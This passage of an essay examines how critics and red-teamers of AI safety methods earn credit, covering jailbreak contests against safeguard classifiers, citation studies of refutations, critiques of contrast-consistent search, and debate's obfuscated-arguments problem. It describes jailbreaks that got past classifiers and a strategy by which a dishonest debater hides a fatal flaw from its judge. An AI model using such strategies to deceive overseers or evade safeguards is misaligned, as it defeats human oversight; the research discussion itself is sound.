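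Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than it would have been for SIKE. SIKE was still a candidate in a competition when its attackers published, while a jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone do harm before the company has time to respond. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a technique the lowest discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a researcher who says nothing makes the jailbreak less dangerous. The case for secrecy is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, though the same technique might still work on another company's model. The company could then publish the finder's name and a general description without giving away the technique.

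Anthropic did something close to this after its public demo. It stated what each winner had achieved and named them all: Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova (who had entered as a team), Valen Tagliabue, Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana. By contrast, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the next version of the classifiers, thanks its red-teamers as a group. It names four people who gave feedback and several organisations that tested the system. It also names two contributors who red-teamed the classifiers, but under a heading for authors' contributions, so being an author apparently helped a red-teamer get named.

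The Kaggle contest offered the most of what an academic would want. Its organisers encouraged teams to publish their code under a permissive licence and required them to explain how they had found each flaw. It ended with a symposium where winners and honourable mentions presented their work after talks by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. One participant, ndurner, describes this in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* and names a project by two other entrants as a favourite, which is a small example of how entrants can gain a reputation.

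Entrants' employers also publicized the results. MCML, a German research centre, announced that Shuo Chen and his team had finished in the top 20, and gave the title of their work. Holistic AI, which won one of the ten prizes, used its announcement to promote its AI governance software. For a company selling such software, the publicity may be worth as much as the prize.

There is less evidence about citations and jobs. Someone barred from describing a jailbreak can't collect citations for it, and a winning prompt in a public contest usually has no paper to cite unless somebody writes one. Kahn reports that Gray Swan gives newcomers certificates and invites its best performers to work on testing for real clients. One of those performers was a lawyer from Melbourne who came top in the original Arena. Anthropic ended its report on the demo with an invitation to apply for research jobs on jailbreaks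 and safeguards. None of this shows that a winner got a job because of a jailbreak, but Gray Swan has created a direct route from winning a contest to professional testing.

### When a jailbreak counts against the method

A jailbreak shows that one set of safeguards on one model failed, but it may reveal very little about the method used to build them. The only flaw may be one that the developer can fix by training a new classifier to block the successful input.

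In June 2026, a jailbreak led to a model's withdrawal but to little change in the method of safeguarding it. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July.

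Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling this break minor. But its argument doesn't depend only on trusting the company, because anyone with access to the weaker models and Amazon's report could check whether those models produce the same results. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present. If so, a single jailbreak can't refute the method, because nobody sensible has claimed that it stops all of them.

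The same applies to the universal jailbreak in the February 2025 demo. Before the demo, Anthropic had written that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, and had claimed only that finding one would take much more effort. Entrants found one after several days, which broke that version of the safeguard but was consistent with the claim. SIKE's designers had made no such allowance, so one practical attack was enough to end the scheme.

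A jailbreak counts against a method when the failure comes from the method's design, so that more training examples wouldn't be expected to fix it. Part of the original classifiers' design failed this way. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output, and further testing found attacks that neither could reliably catch because the harm was visible only when the two were read together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. This cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then added a first check that uses little computing power and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

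In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the new system and no universal jailbreak. The attacks had refuted the idea that separate checks were enough, but not the broader idea of training classifiers from written principles. The people who found the attacks would do much better to be credited with that result than with a prompt that Anthropic could block the next day.

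Many failures together can also refute a method, even when no single failure could. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts, many based on the most effective known attacks, and tested them on Claude. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Claude had already been trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. One successful prompt would have suggested a gap in that training. The 86% success rate, together with contestants' success against every company's models in the 2024 Arena, is strong evidence that such training was not enough on its own against a determined attacker. Anthropic in effect accepted this by adding classifiers as a second layer of protection.

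Even if every patch works, the side effects can add up to an argument against a method. The classifier that restored Fable 5 also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. If each new jailbreak required a patch like this, the safeguards would eventually become too annoying to use, as the first prototype was. Someone assessing the method therefore needs to know how many jailbreaks people have found and what side effects the fixes had, but private bounties tend to conceal this information.

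During the Fable 5 dispute, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of automated attacks on language models described in a 2023 paper. He thought the classifiers were relevant but couldn't tell whether they had solved the problem. A company's report that it has blocked a particular technique in over 99% of cases doesn't settle whether it has dealt with the whole class.

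Anthropic partly accounts for the difference in its draft severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Assessors may then raise the rating for several reasons, including that the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to fix. Such jailbreaks are the most likely to count against the underlying method.

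But the scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, not how much it reveals about the safeguard. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score zero now that every scanner detects it. The safeguard fails in the same way in both cases. A cryptographer would give both the same credit, since the cleverness of an attack on a cipher doesn't depend on what the decrypted messages say.

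Getting past the classifiers with a jailbreak also tells researchers little about whether a training method produces honest models, which was the question in the eliciting-latent-knowledge contest. The classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and they would block a dangerous answer whether or not the model shared its developers' goals. Contests on hijacked agents are slightly more relevant because they test whether a model keeps following its user's instructions when someone else interferes, but there too a human attacker causes the failure.

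### Criticism or product testing

Organisers believe these contests do more than find bugs. In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an employee of HackerOne, which ran the demo, argues that outside researchers' curiosity and persistence complement the work of model builders, who concentrate on defence. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so it has a financial interest in this view. But the contests do bring in people, such as the Melbourne lawyer, who would be unlikely to write a critique of an alignment plan. They also give beginners a clear result, whereas someone who posts an objection on a forum may never learn whether it was any good.

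The Arena attracted about 15,000 people, judging by its online chat group, but Fredrikson told Kahn that the number would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them interested. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The relaunched Arena has easier challenges for newcomers, which stay open between competitions.

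One reason to think these contests merely test products is that the sponsor controls them. It picks the model, writes the questions, judges the answers and, in the private programmes, decides what anyone may say afterwards. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) places the Kaggle challenge in the context of rapid product releases. OpenAI opened the challenge on the day it released gpt-oss-20b, so people could download the model before anyone had entered. The findings could improve later models, but OpenAI couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

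The private bounties fit this description well. They give a company useful warnings and pay some people for their time, but other researchers can't learn from attacks they aren't allowed to read about. The Kaggle challenge fits it much less well, despite its timing, because entrants had to explain their reasoning in public and people from competing laboratories judged it. This process is fairly close to how cryptographers criticise each other's work.

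Even so, entrants could criticise only what the organisers gave them to attack. Entries had to show a forbidden answer or a hijacked agent, so someone who could prove that a company's whole approach to training honest models was unsound would have had nothing to submit.

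## Why refutations go uncited

Most critics of alignment plans never win a contest or sell a jailbreak to a company, so any credit they get has to come from other researchers, mainly as citations. Castryck and Decru could count on citations after they broke SIKE. Critics elsewhere often complain that people ignore them. This complaint combines several claims that need different evidence.

The simplest claim is that refutations receive fewer citations than the work they refute, which anyone can check by counting. A stronger claim is that papers cite the refuted work without citing the refutation, which can be tested by checking those papers' reference lists. The most serious claim is that researchers still treat refuted work as sound. Testing this requires reading the citing papers, not just their reference lists, because people also cite a paper for background, for its methods or to disagree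 with it.

The studies below come from fisheries science, psychology, economics and science in general. None of them measures citations in alignment research, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

### How many citations critics receive

Refutations receive far fewer citations than their targets. Jeannette Banobi and colleagues studied seven widely cited fisheries papers and the 24 rebuttals to them. According to F1000's *Rebut this*, the papers had 2,982 citations in total and the rebuttals had 323. On average, an original paper received about 17 times as many citations per year as a rebuttal.

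Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. These comments challenge earlier papers in the journal, usually after reanalysing the data. They averaged seven citations a year, while the papers they challenged averaged 74 over the same period. The journal is one of the most prestigious in economics and refereed every comment, so an obscure venue can't explain the gap. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) examines critical letters in elite journals because these should be the easiest criticisms to notice, but the letters still drew only a small fraction of their targets' citations.

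But Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024) point out in *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* that this is the wrong comparison for someone deciding whether to write a criticism. The relevant comparison is with the citations they would have received for the paper they would otherwise have written. Critics tend to choose famous papers by well-known researchers, and few critics would have written a famous paper if they had spent the time on something else.

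Coupé and his co-authors collected 428 replications in economics, which are studies that repeat or recheck earlier work, and found that they received about a tenth as many citations as their targets. They also compared 395 of the replications with other papers that cited the same target and came out in the same year. The replications averaged 3.39 citations a year, 21% fewer than the other papers' average of 4.3. But if each comparison group is represented by its median paper, the 4.3 falls to 2.17, and the replications average more than 50% more citations. The results differ because a few ordinary papers become highly cited and raise the average, and replications are less likely to do so.

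Other versions of the comparison gave results from a 51% penalty to a 227% benefit. Some evidence also suggested that replications fare better when they don't fully support the original. A critic who can get a replication published therefore doesn't clearly lose citations by writing it. But the sample contains only published replications, so it doesn't cover criticism that appears only in a blog post or is never released.

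The type of paper may also matter more to a career than the citations it earns. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked the *Review*'s past editors why comments had fallen from over 10% of its papers in the 1980s to 2–3%, Orley Ashenfelter said he believed comments don't earn the same "points" in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt suspected that many economists would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one, openly or by implication, than spend months arguing with its authors. These are two editors' impressions, but if they are right, some criticism in economics appears in papers that look like ordinary research.

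### Papers that cite only the target

The evidence that papers leave out the refutation is stronger. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 205 references to the criticised papers in the *American Economic Review* and two other leading journals. Only 41 (20%) came with a reference to the comment. Many of the omissions may have been harmless, because some comments confirm the original or dispute a minor point. The researchers therefore rated how necessary it was to cite each comment, and asked the authors on both sides to do the same. The pattern was similar even for comments that raters thought should be cited.

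The figure is even lower in psychology. Von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* follows 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication. Some of these replications succeeded, and authors have less reason to mention a successful one, so this low rate overstates how often they ignored failed replications.

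*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* reports that the people who cite critical letters mostly work on closely related subjects, while researchers in more distant subjects overlook them. This seems to be part of why refutations go uncited. It is unfortunate, since the researchers who overlook the letters are presumably the least able to spot the flaw themselves.

Authors who cite a refutation may still misunderstand it. Banobi and colleagues sorted citations of the fisheries rebuttals by how much the citing papers agreed with the original papers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011), the researchers had to add an unexpected category for authors who cited a rebuttal as though it supported the paper it rebutted.

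### Whether people still trust refuted work

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments three large projects had tried to repeat. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations each than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap existed before the failed replications appeared, so they can't have caused it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, and that interesting results also attract citations, but they stress that their data can't test this.

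More important for critics, the gap didn't close significantly after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked about 2,000 later papers that cited 34 of the failed findings, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

The study's press release said that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more", when the real difference was 153 citations. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), points out this error and includes an objection from Carol Ting. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted a finding as replicated only if the repeat experiment gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. Ting and the blogger argue that one repeat can't show whether a paper is replicable, because another attempt might give a different result.

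A reader of the post warned that if the organisers of replication projects choose papers that are both famous and doubtful, their samples could show a link between fame and failure that doesn't exist in science generally. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this by using only projects with objective rules for choosing papers. But another reader, who had carried out a successful replication for the psychology project, complained that later analyses, including this one, kept leaving that replication out because the original result hadn't been significant.

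These objections weaken the comparison between the two groups more than they weaken the 12% figure, which doesn't depend on that comparison. The 12% figure shows that most authors don't warn their readers about a failed replication, but we can't tell from it how many of them still believe the finding, because an author who doesn't mention the failure isn't necessarily relying on the result.

Several studies have found little evidence that researchers cite a paper less after it is refuted, as they eventually should if they stopped trusting it. Schafmeister's *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 psychology replications and found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results. Von Hippel estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5–9% compared with a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In economics, Ankel-Peters and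 colleagues saw no effect of comments on the original papers' citations, even when a comment had found serious problems, though they judged this from graphs rather than a statistical test.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, did find a decline. They compared the citations that 228 psychology papers received after failing to replicate with the number predicted from each paper's earlier record. The papers averaged about 20.8 citations a year instead of the predicted 24.1, or 14% fewer, and the gap grew with time. The two earlier psychology studies had samples less than half as large and could easily have missed an effect of this size. But other things may have contributed to the decline, such as psychologists' growing distrust of older methods. Clark and colleagues also didn't check whether the remaining citations were favourable.

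Even a strong refutation seems to change how a finding is cited only slowly. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues studied prominent findings that several laboratories had jointly contradicted. According to Clark and colleagues' summary, favourable citations declined slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly.

Retraction appears to have a larger effect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that papers receive significantly fewer citations after they are retracted. A journal can attach a retraction notice to the paper itself, where readers will see it, but critics usually can't attach their refutations.

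### Corrections in machine learning

Machine learning lacks even that remedy in most cases, because its main venues are conferences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the largest conferences have no proper way to correct their record. These conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper after accepting it, and only the authors can withdraw it. One conference, ICLR, allows public comments on submissions, but few people read them and no independent expert checks them.

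In one of the paper's cases, a team claimed that its new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that the team had tuned the older optimiser badly, so the comparison was unfair. He reported this only on Twitter, and said publicly that the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. In another case, the critic published an article in the peer-reviewed online journal *Distill*, but it has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

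A third paper, on a method called Doc2Vec, has nearly 14,000 citations even though one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results couldn't be reproduced. Readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from around the internet.

One of the examples comes from alignment. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, an influential OpenAI paper on training models from people's preferences, gives a formula for how far a model moves from its original behaviour when researchers have it write several answers and keep the one that a second model scores highest. Later researchers used the formula to study what happens when developers push a model too hard towards a high score. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the true figure can be much lower. If a model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of ten changes nothing, yet the formula gives the same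 positive figure as for any other model. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to work out how the correct figure would change the earlier results.

The paper acknowledges that these are anecdotes, and some concern its authors' own disputes. The 2% figure comes from a single pair of papers, a critique and its very prominent target, and Coupé and his co-authors warn against that kind of comparison. It is still well below the average of about 10% for replications in economics. The optimiser case is better evidence about incentives, because the critic explained why he hadn't written a paper.

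### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the large conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, whose papers would have their own reviewing standards and the same prestige as other papers. Each submission would have to make a rigorous case against something central to an earlier paper, and reviewers would give more weight to criticism of influential work. The criticised authors would take part in the review. The conference would then link the critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections.

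The precedent is the datasets and benchmarks track that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2021 because researchers had too little incentive to publish that kind of work. Schaeffer and colleagues also include a sample submission, a critique of a paper that ICLR selected for a talk in 2025.

One objection to a special track is that good critiques already get into the main programme and sometimes win awards there. The paper argues that critiques have a harder time getting in, because reviewers often don't care about the work under attack, and a few have ties to it. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which the proposed criteria are meant to exclude. Refutations can also be wrong. The paper cites a team that reported breaking a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.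 The risk of such errors is a good reason to involve the original authors as reviewers, although they will have the most to lose.

A link to the critique on the original paper's page would probably do more good than the track, because it might reach people who would never have searched for criticism. Publishing a critique adds to its author's CV, but the *American Economic Review* already publishes critiques and most economists still cite only the original paper. Neither measure would help much with proposals that appear only on a forum or a company's website, since the track is for criticism of published machine learning papers.

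NeurIPS accepted the proposal for its 2025 position paper track and included it in its panel discussion *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* (2025). Neither step commits the conference to creating the proposed track, and it is unclear whether any major conference had adopted one by late 2026.

### Finding a model's knowledge without labels

Critics of contrast-consistent search (CCS), a well-known alignment method, fared better than these studies might suggest. Collin Burns and colleagues described CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It addresses the problem behind the eliciting-latent-knowledge contest, and uses no labels so that training won't reward a reporter for copying people's mistakes.

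It starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model reads both, and CCS records its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A small classifier called a probe turns these into two probabilities: p⁺, that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible across all the questions:

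(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part penalises hedging. A probe that answers 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, while one that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features inside a model other than truth would be this consistent.

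In March 2023 Fabien Roger published a critique, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, on a forum. He confirmed that a single probe could work across several sets of questions, but he found that untrained probes with random settings averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier sets. This is possible because the method reverses all of a probe's answers if more than half are wrong, so even a useless probe can't score below 50%. Roger also repeated the search 20 times, each time excluding the directions in the activations that it had already found, and accuracy fell only slightly, so CCS hadn't isolated one feature that was obviously the model's belief.

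One of the original authors replied that he agreed with most of this. He accepted that future work should include a comparison with random probes, and said the team had already corrected the description of a misleading figure for the published version. He disputed some of the interpretation, pointing out that improving accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth, and that the 20 probes might all be sorting statements in the same way. Roger's post was thus a critique with one clear correction rather than a refutation of the whole method. Another forum post, *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, questions whether the original paper's test with misleading text was hard enough, since only one of six models did much worse on it.

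That December, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) published a refutation, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. It proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature. For any property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe answers p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first part of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is zero. The second part is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero, so the probe gets a perfect score without learning anything about truth.

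Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this proves only that such probes could exist, so they ran experiments to test whether training would find them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and asked whether each review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. This is close to the human simulator that the Alignment Research Center had feared.

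A Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar and colleagues compares CCS with a random probe and cites Roger's forum post for the idea. About a dozen later posts and comments also link to his post. Comparing citation totals would show little more about whether researchers had absorbed the criticism, since a paper may cite CCS as a method to build on, a baseline to beat or an example of what goes wrong.

### Obstacles particular to alignment

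Much alignment criticism appears in forum posts, and Roger's experience shows that a post can get a serious reply and a citation. It helped that he gave other researchers a baseline they could add to their own experiments. A post that only argues against a plan gives them less reason to cite it. Most of the links to Roger's post are in other posts, which a hiring committee looking at academic citations would probably never see. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers can dismiss a critique of their peer-reviewed paper until people lose interest if the critique exists only on a blog.

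Missing links are a problem mainly when a post criticizes a paper. If the target is also a post, the forum automatically lists later posts that link to it. Burns wrote a post about the method's place in alignment, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, and a January 2024 comment there links to Roger's critique. Someone who downloads the paper sees neither the forum's list nor the comment.

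The field's small size could help or hinder criticism. Roger thanks two of the original authors for answering many questions, which must have made his critique more accurate. But a critic may later need a job, a reference or a grant from the people he criticises or their friends, so he may prefer to tell them about a flaw privately. If everyone close to the work already knows about the flaw, nobody may bother to write it up, and outsiders will go on citing the original. This explanation is plausible, but it would take interviews with critics and funders to show how often criticism is lost this way.

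### A break that won best paper

Despite these obstacles, a break can still earn credit in a neighbouring field. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner won a best paper award at the machine learning conference ICML for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which they attacked defences against adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes that make a classifier go wrong, such as a photograph with a few slightly altered pixels.

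An attacker usually finds these changes by following the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. Many defences made this calculation useless, for instance by adding a step that has no gradient or by altering the image at random. The usual attacks then failed, and the designers concluded that the classifier was robust. Athalye and his co-authors replaced the step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and averaged over the random changes. They examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year and found that seven depended on obscuring the gradient. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the threat model stated in each paper.

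Publication evidently mattered, since a blog post can't win best paper. The attack won even though no conference procedure linked it to the defence papers, so missing links may harm readers more than critics. It also won even though researchers on adversarial examples were a fairly small community who often reviewed each other's work.

The attack also had advantages that most alignment critiques lack. It exposed a mistake that many teams were making and gave researchers a way to test future defences. Schaeffer and colleagues mention another award-winning critique, a 2021 paper that re-examined more than 16 prominent reinforcement learning papers and found that many supposed improvements weren't real. By contrast, the optimiser critic and the author in *Distill* had each attacked a single paper. Two prizes are too few to establish a rule, but a critic probably does better by finding a flaw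 that many papers share. Farquhar and colleagues took this approach when they tested other label-free methods alongside CCS and proposed checks for future ones.

A refutation needs a specific claim to refute, however many proposals it covers. Soares criticised about a dozen alignment plans at once, but their authors could deny having made the claims he attacked. Athalye and his co-authors attacked proposals whose creators had claimed a particular accuracy against a particular attacker. Carlini later complained that InstaHide, a privacy scheme that had won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, came with no such claim. As Schaeffer and colleagues quote him, "defining an attack necessarily requires a definition to break". Without one, he argued, nobody could write a paper claiming to have broken the scheme, so there would be nothing to cite.

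## Why refutations are left unresolved

Readers can find a refutation through a citation and still not know whether it is right. Resolving that requires a public record of one of three outcomes. In a withdrawal, the proponents accept the refutation and give up the proposal, as the SIKE team did. In a repair, someone changes the proposal so that the refutation no longer applies, and states what the new version claims and assumes. In a successful defence, the proponents show that the refutation contains a mistake or is aimed at a claim they never made, and the critics or other competent people agree.

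Refutations stay unresolved when proponents reply without successfully defending their proposals, or move on to other work without withdrawing them. Three well-known alignment proposals from 2016 to 2018 drew serious objections within about two years, but by late 2026 only one of them, debate, had been repaired.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). When the debaters disagree about a complicated claim, they split it into simpler ones and argue about one of those, until they reach a claim the judge can check. If one AI has written a large program and the other says it contains a bug, they might end up arguing about which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

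The 2018 paper proved that a judge with modest computing power could in principle settle extremely hard problems this way. But the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper's only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits. Irving and his co-authors said it would take significant research to find out whether debate worked with human judges.

Barnes and Christiano describe some of that later research in *Debate update*. People debated physics questions in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them, and the team changed the rules to stop them. With AI debaters, the remedy for ambiguity would be to save a copy of the debater when it makes each statement, so that its opponent can question the copy later.

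In December 2020, the team reported one trick they couldn't stop, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find.

Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The honest debater runs the test and says that the number has factors. The dishonest debater says it has none. He divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater challenges a range, the dishonest one divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. After six rounds of guessing, the honest debater has a one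 in a million chance of having picked the false claim every time. The dishonest debater therefore wins, because the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular argument would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they also gave a recipe that works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

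1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. The debater can split each assertion in the same way, using new statements, to get four claims, one of which is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which still only one is false.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this with ordinary-sounding claims for every physics question they were studying. An honest argument may look the same, since it can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain an error. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either case. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments short enough, or robust enough, for random checks to expose a fatal flaw. They thought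 many important decisions would need other kinds of arguments, and wrote, "We don't have a fix."

Christiano helped write both the proposal and the most serious objection to it. He and Barnes acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added evidence that people could exploit the problem in ordinary language.

Nobody withdrew the debate proposal as a result, and in January 2021 another researcher, replying in part to Barnes, called debate probably the most exciting direction in safety research.

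### Two repairs and their assumptions

The first formal answer came in November 2023, when *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, instead of splitting a claim and examining only a small part of it. The AI that wrote the program would have to document how every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post from June 2024, points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

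The second answer went back to splitting claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true, so he doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction, and loses it if she is wrong.

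Suppose that Alice has ten subclaims, one of them false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If the judge checks it straight away, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. In the full protocol, earlier rounds compare Bob's estimates with each other and the judge steps in only at the end, but Alice still can't gain from hiding an error if she doesn't know where it is.

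Bob can also use this answer against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false but he doesn't know which, so he again gives each a 90% chance of being true. He has now completely rejected a correct argument, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, so Alice gains very little by exposing him.

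The proof therefore requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument, one that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Let ε be the largest chance that any subclaim is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion is wrong is never more than ρ × ε. In the ten-step argument, ε is 0.1 and Bob can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ has to be at least 10. For a hundred-step chain, it would be 100. By contrast, suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

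Training also takes fewer debates when ρ is small. Developers need on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds, to get a useful signal about which answers to reward. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because a dishonest prover still can't win on average. The proof also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim an honest argument raises, and that Bob can draw on whatever Alice knows. Irving acknowledged in a forum discussion that a much stronger Alice might handle arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The proof shows only that a successful Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and developers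 would have to hope that ordinary training found something similar. The bound on Bob's computing needs contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and for ten subclaims that factor is about a billion.

Barnes did not think this dealt with her objection. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on the Alignment Forum that June, she praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She had asked for a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look similar. In her view, the new protocol rejects both and doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading. A version dated July 2026 keeps the title, although the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

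Irving and Brown-Cohen agree that they haven't settled whether most real questions have stable arguments. They had shown that enough independent evidence for each claim would produce a stable argument. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens if the evidence isn't independent, which Irving and Brown-Cohen had listed as an open problem. Its author doesn't work on debate and posted it partly hoping that a specialist would check it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou present what they call the first complete test of the debate protocol with trained language models. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

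An early version of the 2025 paper defined stability wrongly, which invalidated its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had a precise theorem to attack, found and corrected the mistake, and are now three of the paper's six authors. This is the clearest case in alignment of a break that was resolved and earned academic credit.

### The off-switch game

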